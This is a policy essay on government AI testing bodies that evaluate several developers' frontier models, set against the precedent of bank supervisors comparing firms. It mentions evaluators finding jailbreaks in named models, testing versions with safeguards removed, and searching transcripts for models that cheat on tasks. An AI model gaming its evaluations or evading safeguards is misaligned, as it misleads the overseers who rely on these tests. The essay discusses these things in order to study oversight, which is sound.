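# Government AI evaluators that test every leading developer's models: the value and the risk of the comparison they hold

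## Who tests AI models for governments, and what they learn

Governments have begun to test the most capable AI models themselves, often before developers release them. The AI Security Institute (AISI) in the United Kingdom and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the United States lead this work. Both test models from several competing companies, so their staff can compare one company's results with another's, which no company can do with its rivals' unreleased models.

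These evaluators test models from frontier developers, the firms that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. *Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026), a report from the London defence think tank RUSI, defines a frontier model as one at the cutting edge of capability, typically a large language model and often built with a very large amount of computing.

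An evaluation is a structured test of an AI model. Some evaluations measure capability. The tester might have the model try to break into a simulated company network and see how far it gets, or ask it to assist with laboratory work that could help someone make a pathogen. Other evaluations test safeguards, which are meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, and many add classifiers, which are separate programs that scan conversations and block dangerous material. Evaluators test these safeguards by acting as attackers and looking for jailbreaks, which are tricks that get past the safeguards.

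Pre-deployment access is permission to run these tests before a model's public release. The developer can then fix weaknesses before they reach customers, and the evaluator learns about products that competitors have not yet seen.

### The British and American evaluators

The British government set up AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. DSIT, the science and technology department that housed the institute, presented the change as a "reset". DSIT lasted until 2026, when ministers split its responsibilities between two other departments and the Cabinet Office, according to the government's page on the *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*.

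The AI Security Institute (AISI) is large for a body of its kind. In mid-2026 it reported £66 million in annual funding and more than 100 technical staff, and it has priority use of the government's research supercomputers. Developers take it seriously. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, it withheld the model from the public, fearing it could find and exploit flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

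AISI has much less legal power than its reputation suggests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it cannot compel a company to share a model, and that only legislation could change this. It also cannot delay a release. In a House of Lords debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a peer said that AISI had found ways around the guardrails of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable 5, that some of these could yield instructions for producing dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models before launch. Anthropic may have fixed some of the flaws before then, but the company alone decided to release the models.

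The American evaluator began as the US AI Safety Institute, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* traces to a 2023 executive order under President Biden. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, then CAISSI in the autumn of 2026, since "super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. It has always been part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency within the Commerce Department.

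CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April 2026 the government hired a director for the center and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since doubled as acting director. The center has stopped publishing its research. The White House planned to bring in three of the center's senior officials, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

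Like AISI, CAISSI works through voluntary agreements. Its mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It must also assess international competition in AI and guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. CAISSI therefore both tests American companies and promotes their interests abroad, an awkward combination for a body that holds those companies' secrets.

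### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 the American center, then still called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* dates to August 2024. It had renegotiated both to fit the Trump administration's priorities. The new agreements meant that one evaluator had agreements with five competing developers, though not with Meta.

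NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. The announcement doesn't break the total down by company or make clear how many of the evaluations took place before release. AISI had tested more than 30 frontier systems by the time of its first trends report, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says*. The two totals are not directly comparable because CAISI's counts evaluations and AISI's counts systems.

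According to the same announcement, developers "frequently" supply the center with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. If a model refuses to write attack code, the tester can't learn how good the code would have been. A version without safeguards shows what the model could do for someone who had defeated them. It is also about the most sensitive thing a developer can lend to an outsider.

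Experts from across government can join the center's evaluations and give feedback through an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. Knowledge of five companies' models can therefore spread well beyond the center, a small office in the Commerce Department.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has built up a similar set of relationships. On the same day in May, it announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes testing safeguards. It also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind and has long worked with Anthropic and OpenAI. The full list is secret. In January 2026, a member of parliament asked whether AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. In the answer, reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister declined to say which models the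 institute could see, citing commercial and security sensitivities.

### What enters the pooled record

The pooled record is everything one evaluator holds about several developers. Outside researchers could assemble parts of it themselves once a model is on sale, but other parts exist only because a developer chose to hand something over.

| Item | What it contains | Who can obtain it |
|---|---|---|
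| Test scores | How well a model did on a set of tasks | Anyone, once the model is public; before that, testers with pre-deployment access |
| Transcripts | What the model wrote and did during each test | The same people as for scores |
| Results without safeguards | What the model can do when nothing holds it back | Testers to whom the developer lends such a version; for openly released models, anyone with the skill to strip the safeguards |
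| Weaknesses found | Working jailbreaks and flaws in the surrounding software | Outside researchers find some; testers with inside knowledge can search more thoroughly |
| Safeguard details | How the developer's classifiers and other defences work | Testers whom the developer has briefed |
| Release plans | Which model is coming, and roughly when | Testers with pre-deployment access |

Anthropic and OpenAI both gave the British AI Security Institute "non-public tooling and safeguard details" for its work on their defences, according to the institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. The American center worked on the same two companies' systems, so the British and American records overlap. The institute also says it has privileged access to companies' development approaches, which suggests that its staff learn something about how models are built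 as well as how the finished models behave.

In one set of cyber tests, AISI gave models internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the most the models could do. According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, this limits how directly the results apply to ordinary customers. Without the rest of the record, a reader could easily mistake the scores for a measure of the product on sale.

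Evaluators also keep some test questions and tasks private so that developers cannot train on them. These are the evaluator's own secrets, but a leak would damage every later comparison between companies.

An evaluator also learns some things only by comparing results across developers. Suppose it tries one jailbreak on models from five companies, and the jailbreak works on four. The evaluator can tell each of the four about its own model, but only the evaluator knows that four companies share the weakness, that the fifth has a defence against it, and what that defence is. This knowledge is the cross-developer comparison, and a single company cannot produce it alone, however careful it is.

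### The EU AI Office

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, also collects material on many developers, though of a different kind. The EU's 2024 AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to keep technical documentation and give it to the office on request. Companies whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk must also evaluate those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

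Companies can voluntarily sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply. Signatories to its safety chapter send the office their safety framework and, for each new model the chapter covers, a report on the risks they found and the safeguards they chose. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

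The office has legal powers that AISI and CAISI lack. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code, for the evaluation. The Act provides for these evaluations when a company's documents are not enough to show whether it complies, and when the office is investigating systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. The Commission has sought outside contractors to help it build the tests.

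The office is allowed to test models, but the Act does not make testing a routine step before release. The office normally receives documents that companies have written about themselves. These documents cover more firms than AISI or CAISI has publicly named, and in a more uniform format, but they are much weaker evidence than the results of a test that an outsider designed and ran.

### What the evaluators do not see

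None of the five companies that have agreements with CAISI is Chinese. CAISI and the AI Security Institute mostly get access to Chinese models after release, when the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 after the Chinese company Z.ai released its weights on 16 June 2026, and the AI Security Institute has run cyber tests on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

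Testers can examine an open-weight model without anyone's permission and remove its safeguards without help. But they get no warning of upcoming releases, no briefing on the developer's defences, no access to models whose weights the developer keeps private, and no chance to have flaws fixed before release. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, describes open models as easy to adopt and hard to control once released. Evaluators can compare the capabilities of open-weight models with those of American firms' models, but they learn little about what the developer has not released.

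Models that companies use only internally are a second gap, and probably a more serious one. A developer can use a model in its own research long before selling it, or without ever selling it. The MPs listed weak controls on such internal use among ten gaps in the British framework. AISI raised a related concern in a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham dated 29 November 2026, and Burnham read parts of it to MPs the next day. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), AISI wrote that AI companies now use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence that this is speeding up development.

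CAISI has tested models that remained unreleased, but the developer chooses which of these to submit and when. If the strongest models are the ones doing research inside the companies, a record built on planned releases will lag behind them by however long the companies wait, and outsiders have no good way to tell how long that is.

### The dispute over British access

The third gap opened in September 2026, when AISI lost access it had come to rely on. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*), and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

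A senior American official explained to Politico that Washington wanted to make sure US systems were secure before developers shared new models with partners. The official added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". If so, the policy had not stopped AISI from testing Mythos in April.

Anthropic appears to have complied. It had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, releasing it only to a set of American organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted the September launches as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI. AISI stood to lose more with Mythos 5.1, because that model had no public version, whereas it could test Opus 5.5 after launch as any customer could, with the safeguards on.

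The reversal came quickly, though the evidence for it is thin. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped its request and that American developers could again give AISI early access. The Reuters account, which the Straits Times published as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), said that representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded to requests for comment.

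Five weeks later Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that access "was restored" after 17 days. Their source is the same Telegraph story, so their account doesn't independently confirm it. The 17 days are the interval between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. AISI may have gone without some models for longer, because Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before Politico published anything.

Neither institute can compel a developer to cooperate, but the episode also shows that the American government has influence over California-based firms that Britain can't match. It could ask two companies to shut out a close ally's testers, and at least one of them seems to have done so.

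Pressure for a British law was already building. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that in July the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, called for a regulator with the power to compel access to models. The MPs' report of 18 November listed the lack of statutory access as another of its ten gaps. On 30 November Burnham told MPs that independent experts should be able to check whether developers manage risks effectively, and that those experts might work inside the companies. This was one of four principles he offered to start a conversation before Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The principles do not legally require any developer to hand over a model.

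## How bank supervisors compare firms with one another

Bank supervisors have the legal access to firms that AISI and CAISI lack, and they have used it for years to compare competitors. Like the AI evaluators, they hold confidential records on many rival firms, so their experience is the closest precedent for the evaluators' pooled record.

A bank knows more about its own loans, traders and computer models than any examiner can learn in a few weeks. But a supervisor can see how the bank's rivals handle the same problems, which is almost the only thing supervisors know better than banks do. Suppose one bank expects to lose 2% of the money it has lent on office buildings, while seven similar banks expect to lose 6%. The first bank may have better borrowers, or it may be underestimating its losses. An examiner who looked only at that bank would have little reason to ask which.

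Comparison also reveals risks that banks share. Each bank may hold an amount of some security that looks tolerable to that bank, while the industry as a whole holds far too much of it. No bank can detect this alone, because that requires adding up all the holdings and no bank can see its rivals' books.

American examiners have traditionally visited banks one at a time, using assumptions and methods that vary between agencies and over time, as Peristiani, Morgan and Savino explain in *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity* (2010). In a horizontal review, supervisors instead ask several banks the same question in one exercise.

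### A Federal Reserve review, step by step

Examiners at the largest American banks follow the Federal Reserve's *LISCC Program Operating Manual*, which is public in redacted form. LISCC is the Large Institution Supervision Coordinating Committee, a group of senior officials who advise on supervising these banks. The manual dates from April 2025 and predates the Fed's new principles limiting horizontal reviews.

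Work starts with an annual plan. Five specialist programmes, on subjects such as capital and liquidity (a bank's ability to meet its obligations in cash), propose topics to an operating committee, which considers the year's list by subject and by bank. Some reviews are mandatory. Staff can propose others because a subject worries them, a problem at one bank might also occur at its peers, or nobody has reviewed the subject lately.

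An examiner in charge then drafts a scope memo that gives the reasons for the review, names the banks, and lists the questions examiners must answer. The questions are broadly the same for every bank, but examiners can adjust them if a bank's business is unusual or if it has open problems in the area.

The Fed can staff a review with one team that visits every bank or with a separate team for each. A single team makes the most sense when an activity is new or supervisors know little about it, because the same people see the full range of what banks do. Separate teams work to common objectives, but their findings are harder to compare accurately afterwards.

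Each large bank also has a dedicated supervisory team that follows it all year. The manual recommends that reviews draw on both the horizontal specialists, who know how several banks manage a given risk, and the dedicated team, which knows why its own bank does things differently. The dedicated team handles contact with the bank and signs the letters.

| Step | Timing |
|---|---|
| Officials vet the scope memo | At least 50 days before the review begins |
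| The dedicated team sends the bank an entry letter asking for documents | At least 37 days before |
| Each examiner drafts a memo of conclusions | Within 7 days of the end of fieldwork |
| The examiner in charge drafts a memo on the bank | Within 21 days |
| The bank receives its letter | Within 60 days |
| Staff enter the findings in a tracking system | Within 10 days of the letter |
| The examiner responsible updates each open finding | At least every 90 days |

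Nobody else may change an examiner's conclusions. A superior who disagrees comments in the margin and records the disagreement in a separate memo. The examiner in charge at each bank brings these papers together. The head of the whole review then writes a memo comparing the banks, which is the supervisors' equivalent of the cross-developer comparison.

Officials vet proposed findings at a formal meeting before sending anything to a bank. A running document records each criticism from the examiner's first draft to the final decision, including the reason for every change and any dissent. For reviews that cover both the largest banks and the tier below them, the Federal Reserve's *Large Financial Institution (LFI) Supervision Operating Manual* (2022) provides for a meeting about each bank, followed by one where a steering group of roughly five to ten officials considers all the banks together.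 The cross-bank meeting is the best safeguard against uneven treatment, because an examiner who calls a weakness serious at one bank will probably learn if a colleague let it pass at another.

Each bank then gets its own letter, with an overall assessment of satisfactory, needs improvement or unsatisfactory. The letter may contain a "matter requiring attention", which the bank must fix within a reasonable time, or a "matter requiring immediate attention", which is more urgent. Under the 2022 manual, examiners never showed their internal papers to banks. By 2025 the Federal Reserve allowed general letters about problems seen at some firms and, after several layers of review, an appendix on the range of practice across banks. Otherwise a bank learned its own result and little about other banks' results.

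Follow-up can take longer than the review. The bank corrects the problem, its internal auditors check the correction, and the finding stays open until examiners verify that the correction is adequate.

### Eleven firms in the turmoil of 2007

Supervisors ran a less formal comparison as the financial crisis began. In the summer of 2007, American subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) lost much of their value, and investors stopped buying the securities banks had made from them. Some large firms lost far more than others, and seven supervisory agencies from France, Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States set out to learn why.

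The Senior Supervisors Group sent a long questionnaire to eleven global banks and securities firms whose results so far had varied widely, and met the firms' senior managers in November 2007. In February 2008 it tested its conclusions with industry representatives, including some from five other firms. It published *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* in March 2008.

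The biggest losses came from the "super-senior" slices of collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs, which banks had made by packaging mortgage securities. CDOs pay their investors in order of priority. The super-senior slices had looked very safe because their holders are paid first and bear losses last, and rating agencies gave the slices their top grade. Some firms kept enormous amounts of them without understanding the risk.

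The supervisors found four practices that tended to distinguish the firms that coped from those that did not. At the better performers, senior managers and business units shared information across the firm. Some of these firms spotted the danger as early as mid-2006, which gave them up to a year to sell or hedge while prices were still reasonable.

Better performers also valued complex securities themselves, and once trouble began they were more likely to sell a small part of a holding to test the price. Weaker firms kept super-senior slices on their books at or near full value while the underlying mortgages went bad. They relied on the rating agencies' opinions, even though they had sophisticated credit analysis elsewhere in the business.

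The firms that fared better followed two other practices. They charged their business units for activities that might suddenly need funding, which gave the units a reason to limit those activities. They also used several measures of risk and changed the assumptions as markets moved. Some of the weaker firms had assumed that a top-rated CDO slice would be as steady as a top-rated corporate bond.

The group found the same kind of split in CDOs, in lending to heavily indebted companies, and in running investment vehicles that did not appear on the banks' balance sheets. Banks had planned to sell the corporate loans but found no buyers. When the investment vehicles ran short of money, some banks rescued them to protect their own reputations, though they had no legal duty to do so.

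No firm could have produced these findings alone. A bank that had lost billions could tell its shareholders that nobody saw the collapse coming, and its managers may have believed it, but the supervisors knew that some of its competitors had foreseen it and acted.

The evidence is weaker than it appears, because the supervisors knew which firms had done well before they judged how the firms were run. That knowledge makes it easy to see good management at a firm that has just escaped a disaster. Their judgements also rested mainly on discussions with the firms. The Senior Supervisors Group warned in its covering letter that it had finished its analysis before the turmoil was over.

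The warning proved apt within two weeks of publication, when Bear Stearns, one of the largest American securities firms, collapsed into a rescue sale. The Senior Supervisors Group's follow-up, *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008* (2009), reported that the events of that year had exposed firms whose business models depended too heavily on uninterrupted funding. A comparison can show which firms are stronger than their peers, but even those firms may be too weak to withstand a crisis.

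### The 2009 stress test

By early 2009 investors could not tell which American banks were sound. On 10 February the government announced that it would test the 19 largest bank holding companies, the parent companies of banking groups. Together they held about $10 trillion in assets, two-thirds of the total in the American banking system. The test would check whether each had enough capital to keep lending through a worse recession than forecasters expected. Capital is the funds that absorb losses before depositors and other creditors lose money.

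Each bank estimated its losses and profits over the next two years under an expected scenario and a harsher one. In the harsher scenario, the economy shrank by 3.3% in 2009 and stayed flat in 2010, house prices fell another 22% in 2009, and unemployment rose to 8.9%. Supervisors gave the banks ranges of plausible loss rates, then challenged the banks' estimates, asked for more confidential data and made their own projections. More than 150 staff from three federal agencies took part. A bank whose projected capital fell short of the required level had a "capital gap" and had to file a plan for filling it by November. The Treasury would supply the money if private investors would not.

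Every bank faced the same scenario in the same weeks, so the supervisors could compare each bank's forecast with eighteen others. Peristiani and colleagues suggest that this gave the supervisors grounds to reject first estimates that were not credible. The shared scenario also meant that the banks' capital gaps could be measured on the same scale.

The government published the results on 7 May 2009. Ten banks had gaps, ranging from about $0.6 billion to $33.9 billion and totaling $75 billion. Analysts had expected a total of $100 billion to $200 billion.

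Peristiani, Morgan and Savino, who worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, wanted to know whether any of this was news to investors. They used an event study, a method that looks for unusual movements in share prices around an announcement. For each of the 18 banks with listed shares, they estimated how its price normally moved with financial shares in general, using data from mid-2006 to mid-2007, before the crisis. They then calculated:

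*abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)*

Here *a* and *b* describe the bank's normal behaviour. A large abnormal return suggests that investors learned something. The researchers added up these returns over the three days around each of four events: the announcement of the test, a clarification in late February, the release of the method in April, and the results.

Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman, told Congress that the government would not use the test as a basis for nationalising banks, and the Treasury explained the terms on which it would provide capital. After these clarifications, shares jumped in the banks that the test later found to have capital gaps, while shares in the others hardly moved. Investors had evidently worked out which banks were weak more than two months before the government told them.

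Investors had not worked out how weak the banks were. When the results appeared, shares in the banks with gaps rose again, which makes sense given that the total gap was smaller than expected. To allow for this, the researchers used the February jump in each bank's share price as a stand-in for the gap investors had expected. With that adjustment, shares in banks with larger gaps relative to their assets did worse on the news. Morgan (2011) concluded in *Stress Test Success and Bank Opacity*, a summary for the New York Fed's blog, that banks lie somewhere between "black boxes" and "open books".

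The finding depends heavily on the adjustment, because without it the size of a bank's gap explains almost none of the movement in its share price. The February jump is also an imperfect measure of expectations, since it reflects both the size of the expected gap and relief about nationalisation. The sample of 18 banks is small. The journal version, Morgan, Peristiani and Savino's *The Information Value of the Stress Test* (2014), nevertheless keeps the same conclusion.

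Neretina, Sahin and de Haan (2014), in *Banking stress test effects on returns and risks*, found instead that the 2009 results had no effect on share prices. But they found that the results lowered the price of credit default swaps, which insure investors against a borrower's default. Peristiani and colleagues had also found this, with the price for banks with gaps falling by 59 basis points (0.59 percentage points) relative to the rest. Lenders probably learned something from the results, but the evidence on shareholders is mixed.

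This evidence does not show how much the comparison itself helped. The test also looked ahead, whereas ordinary examinations concentrate on a bank's current condition, and the government published the results and stood ready to cover the banks' shortfalls. Without that money, a test that revealed large shortfalls might have made the panic worse.

### The complaint that comparison makes firms alike

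Critics of horizontal reviews say the reviews create unwritten rules. Examiners see how several banks handle a problem, decide that one does it best, and start to mark the others down. The others copy the leader, which raises the whole range, and at the next review examiners treat practice they accepted the year before as a weakness. No legislature or regulator voted for the new standard, and it may suit the leader's business much better than anyone else's.

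The Fed's 2025 manual allowed examiners to use a horizontal review to describe the range of practice among banks and to "calibrate" their assessments against it. It also gave an example of a suggestion an examiner might make aloud at the end of a review, which was that a practice was not required but many banks of similar size had adopted it. Staff had to tell the bank that they would not follow up on the suggestion. A bank manager who hears such a remark from the people who set the bank's rating may well still treat it as an instruction.

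If every bank adopts the same model of risk, they will all have the same blind spot and get into trouble at once. In the 2007 losses, firms that had borrowed the rating agencies' view of super-senior CDOs erred in the same direction. The Fed kept the models for its annual stress tests secret, a policy that banks have contested. According to Neretina and colleagues, an important reason for the secrecy was to stop banks from abandoning their own models and copying the Fed's.

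A good defence of the practice is that new activities have no written standard, and supervisors can hardly write a sensible one without looking at what firms do. The Senior Supervisors Group used its 2008 findings to set expectations for individual firms. Banks that aren't compared with others still face unwritten rules, because they are held to the preferences of whichever examiner visits, and a competitor's examiner may have different ones.

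Supervisors can also find out that firms have become too alike only by comparing them. An examiner inside one bank in 2006 might have seen a large but explainable holding of top-rated securities, and would have had to look at several banks to see that they were making the same bet. The harm comes more from treating every difference between firms as a fault than from comparing them, and supervisors can compare firms without treating differences that way.

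### How the Fed changed its rules

The Fed's leadership has accepted a good part of the complaint. Aiken and Williams (2025), in *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, told staff in October 2025 to stop horizontal reviews of large banks unless the deputy director of supervision decides that a particular review's benefits to the safety of those banks and the stability of the financial system outweigh its costs. Examiners must judge each bank against the Fed's own expectations, not against "whatever practice within the peer group is considered to be the best". The Fed must then give the banks the results in confidence, including how each compares with the others in the review.

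*Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) replaced that memo in April 2026 and left these rules essentially unchanged. It added a stricter test for binding criticisms that rest on a threat to a bank's soundness. Examiners may issue one only if the deficiency has already done significant harm to the bank's financial condition, or would create a significant probability of such harm if the bank left it alone, so being worse than its peers is no longer enough. Examiners must also describe, in plain language, the problem and what a satisfactory result would look like.

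Both memos restore "supervisory observations", which are nonbinding comments. Examiners can again tell a bank in writing that most banks do something differently. A written comment is more open than a remark in a meeting, but the bank will have the same worry about what happens if it ignores it.

The memos also weaken follow-up. Examiners should now generally rely on a bank's internal auditors to confirm that it has fixed a problem, and check for themselves only in limited cases, such as when the auditors are ineffective. They also should not keep a finding open to see whether the fix lasts. If the fix fails, they can issue a new finding.

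Measuring banks against stated expectations is a sensible reply to the criticism that supervisors apply unwritten rules. It also lets supervisors detect weaknesses that they would miss if they only ranked banks against their peers. In 2008, for example, a firm could have been among the best of its peers and still have depended far too much on short-term funding.

The cost-benefit test is harder to defend, because a comparison's main benefit is often something nobody knew to look for. According to the Senior Supervisors Group, the firms in its study entered the turmoil in relatively sound condition, generally with far more capital than the rules required. A review of super-senior holdings might easily have failed the test in 2006, because an official weighing it would have seen healthy banks, top-rated securities and a definite bill for staff time.

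Sharing the comparison with the banks also has a drawback. A bank that can see where it stands no longer has to guess what its examiner is thinking. But if it learns that it is the only one of eight to do something a certain way, it may change its practice to match the others without being asked. Disclosure makes the pressure to conform visible, but it could also make firms more alike than secrecy did.

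### Where the precedent fits AI testing and where it fails

AI evaluators can in one way compare firms more easily than bank examiners can. Examiners must reconcile documents, interviews and forecasts that each bank prepares in its own way, while an evaluator can run the same attack on five models and count how often it works. The Fed's reasons for sending a single team to every bank also apply especially strongly to AI, because nearly everything about frontier AI is new and governments know little about it.

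Once a model is on sale, outside researchers can often discover that its safeguards are weak. They have more trouble establishing how much weaker those safeguards are than a rival's under equal conditions, or what the model could do without them. As with the banks' capital gaps in the stress test, the evaluator may add more by measuring the size of the difference than by identifying which developers lag.

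An evaluator could adopt some of the Fed's practices without a new law. It could write a separate memo on each developer and keep the comparison in a different document. It could let testers' conclusions stand and record dissent, so that any attempt by a director to please a company or a minister would be on record. It could also compare its judgements across developers before telling one that its safeguards are poor.

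The Fed's timetable would not work for AI testing. A bank gets its entry letter at least 37 days before the review begins, and its results can arrive up to 60 days after the fieldwork ends. The process can take more than three months, and a developer with a launch date is unlikely to wait that long. Developers also release models at different times. If a model tested in September does worse than a rival tested in April, its safeguards may be weaker or the testers may have improved. Evaluators can check by running the newer attacks on the older model, if they still have access to it.

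The lack of compulsory powers is a more basic problem. The Fed examines bank holding companies under a federal statute, and a bank can't withdraw from a review because it expects to look bad. AISI and CAISI depend on developers to invite them. A developer that fears the comparison can stay out, submit its model late or withhold the version that matters, so the comparison covers only willing firms. The evaluator also has a reason to be gentle with those firms, since one that receives a harsh report could withhold its next model. The EU's AI Office is the exception, since it can demand access.

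Bank examiners also see much more of a firm than AI evaluators do. A dedicated team follows each large bank throughout the year, meets its managers, and reads its internal data and audit reports. AI evaluators mainly see the models that developers submit and what the companies choose to tell them about their defences. They could give a model high marks without learning that the company ignores its own safety staff. The bank supervisors of 2007 found their most useful evidence in how managers talked to each other and who challenged whom.

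Two American initiatives connect AI oversight to bank supervision. New York has placed its AI oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state agency that supervises banks and insurers. The office's staff will have colleagues who examine firms, but its location does not by itself give it a bank supervisor's powers over AI developers. The draft SAFE AI Act would move closer to the banking model by putting government evaluators inside AI companies, much as the Fed assigns a team to each large bank. These evaluators could see internal models and decisions that pre-release tests miss, but they would also learn far more that competitors would like to know.

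AI evaluators also lack agreed standards. In 2009 the supervisors could state a bank's shortfall in dollars because they had capital thresholds to measure it against. Neretina and colleagues give these as 6% of risk-weighted assets (assets adjusted for how risky they are) for a broad measure of capital and 4% for common equity, the part that belongs to ordinary shareholders. Those thresholds are debatable, but nobody has settled any equivalent for AI, such as how many hours of expert attack a model's safeguards should withstand or how much help with a pathogen is too much. The Fed's instruction to judge firms against stated expectations is therefore hard for an AI evaluator to follow. Until governments write such expectations, the best developer's practice is the obvious yardstick, with all the faults that bankers complain of.

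A bank that falls short can also raise money, but a developer with weak safeguards may find that nobody knows how to build strong ones. It could then only restrict the model or not release it.

Finally, there are very few frontier developers. The stress test covered 19 banks, which gave researchers barely enough data. CAISI has agreements with five developers. Five results can't support strong statistical claims about which safety practices work, and a company that receives an anonymous comparison can remove its own result and make a good guess at which of the other four belongs to whom. Copying is also riskier in so small a group. If an evaluator nudges all five towards the same classifier design because it performed best, an attacker who defeats it at one company may be able to defeat it at all of them.

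## The case for one evaluator that sees every developer

Even with only five developers, a body that tests all of them can use simple comparisons to tell whether a company is really ahead or has just tested its own model generously, and whether a fault is limited to that company or common across the industry. Five bodies that each tested one company would struggle to do either, even if each did excellent work.

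### One test for every model

A model's score depends partly on how somebody ran the test. Testers decide which tools the model gets, how they word the instructions, how many attempts it may make and how much computing it may use. Put roughly:

*score = capability + set-up effect + noise*

The set-up effect is what the testing arrangements add to the score. Noise is random variation, since the same model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

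In a hypothetical case, developer B has the more capable model, but developer A has put more work into its testing arrangements.

| Test | Capability | Set-up effect | Noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A tests its own model | 60 | +12 | +1 | 73 |
| Developer B tests its own model | 66 | +3 | −1 | 68 |
| Evaluator tests A's model | 60 | +8 | −1 | 67 |
| Evaluator tests B's model | 66 | +8 | +1 | 75 |

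A leads by 5 points on the developers' own figures, but B leads by 8 on the common test. The evaluator's set-up adds the same amount to both scores, so it cancels out of the difference between them. B's 8-point lead is therefore the true difference of 6 points plus 2 points of luck. Averaging ten independent runs would cut the luck to about a third of its usual size. Repeating the developers' own tests would not have corrected their figures, because A's set-up adds 12 points every time.

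Real set-up effects can be about this large. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 after two years of testing more than 30 models, shows how much depends on the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. In late 2024, the best scaffolds raised success rates on a public software-engineering test by almost 40% over the strongest model with a minimal scaffold. In a separate trial, AISI staff spent two weeks improving one model's scaffold and raised its success rate on cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. Their best scaffold could also reach a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) that an unimproved one needed.

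Testers also have to decide what counts as a success. A model that finds the answer on the internet may get the same mark as one that worked it out, unless somebody reads the transcript. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and CAISI built a tool to search its old transcripts for cheating. If one developer checks carefully for cheating and another doesn't, the careless one will look better. A single evaluator can apply the same rule to both.

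A single evaluator can also give every developer the same private test. AISI wrote private sets of biology and chemistry questions, each with more than 280 open-ended questions, and compared models with people who hold doctorates in those fields. A developer would be unwise to show its own test questions to a rival, but a government body doesn't sell a competing model, so companies have less reason to worry about taking its test.

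A common set-up is fair only if it suits all the models about equally well. If the evaluator's scaffold adds 10 points to A's model and 4 to B's, A gets an unearned 6-point advantage, and the same error will recur in every comparison made with that scaffold. When AISI compared openly released models with private ones in July 2026, it acknowledged that it had probably slightly understated what the open models could do because it hadn't tuned its set-up to them. An evaluator can guard against this by testing each model twice, once with the common set-up and once with the best set-up anyone can find for that model. The second test takes much longer and usually goes better with the developer's help.

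### One company's fault or everyone's

If a fault has a 10% chance of turning up at each of five developers, independently of the others, the chance of finding it at all five is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

| Developers with the fault | Probability if the causes are independent |
|---|---|
| None | 59.0% |
| One | 32.8% |
| Two | 7.3% |
| Three | 0.8% |
| Four | 0.045% |
| Five | 0.001% |

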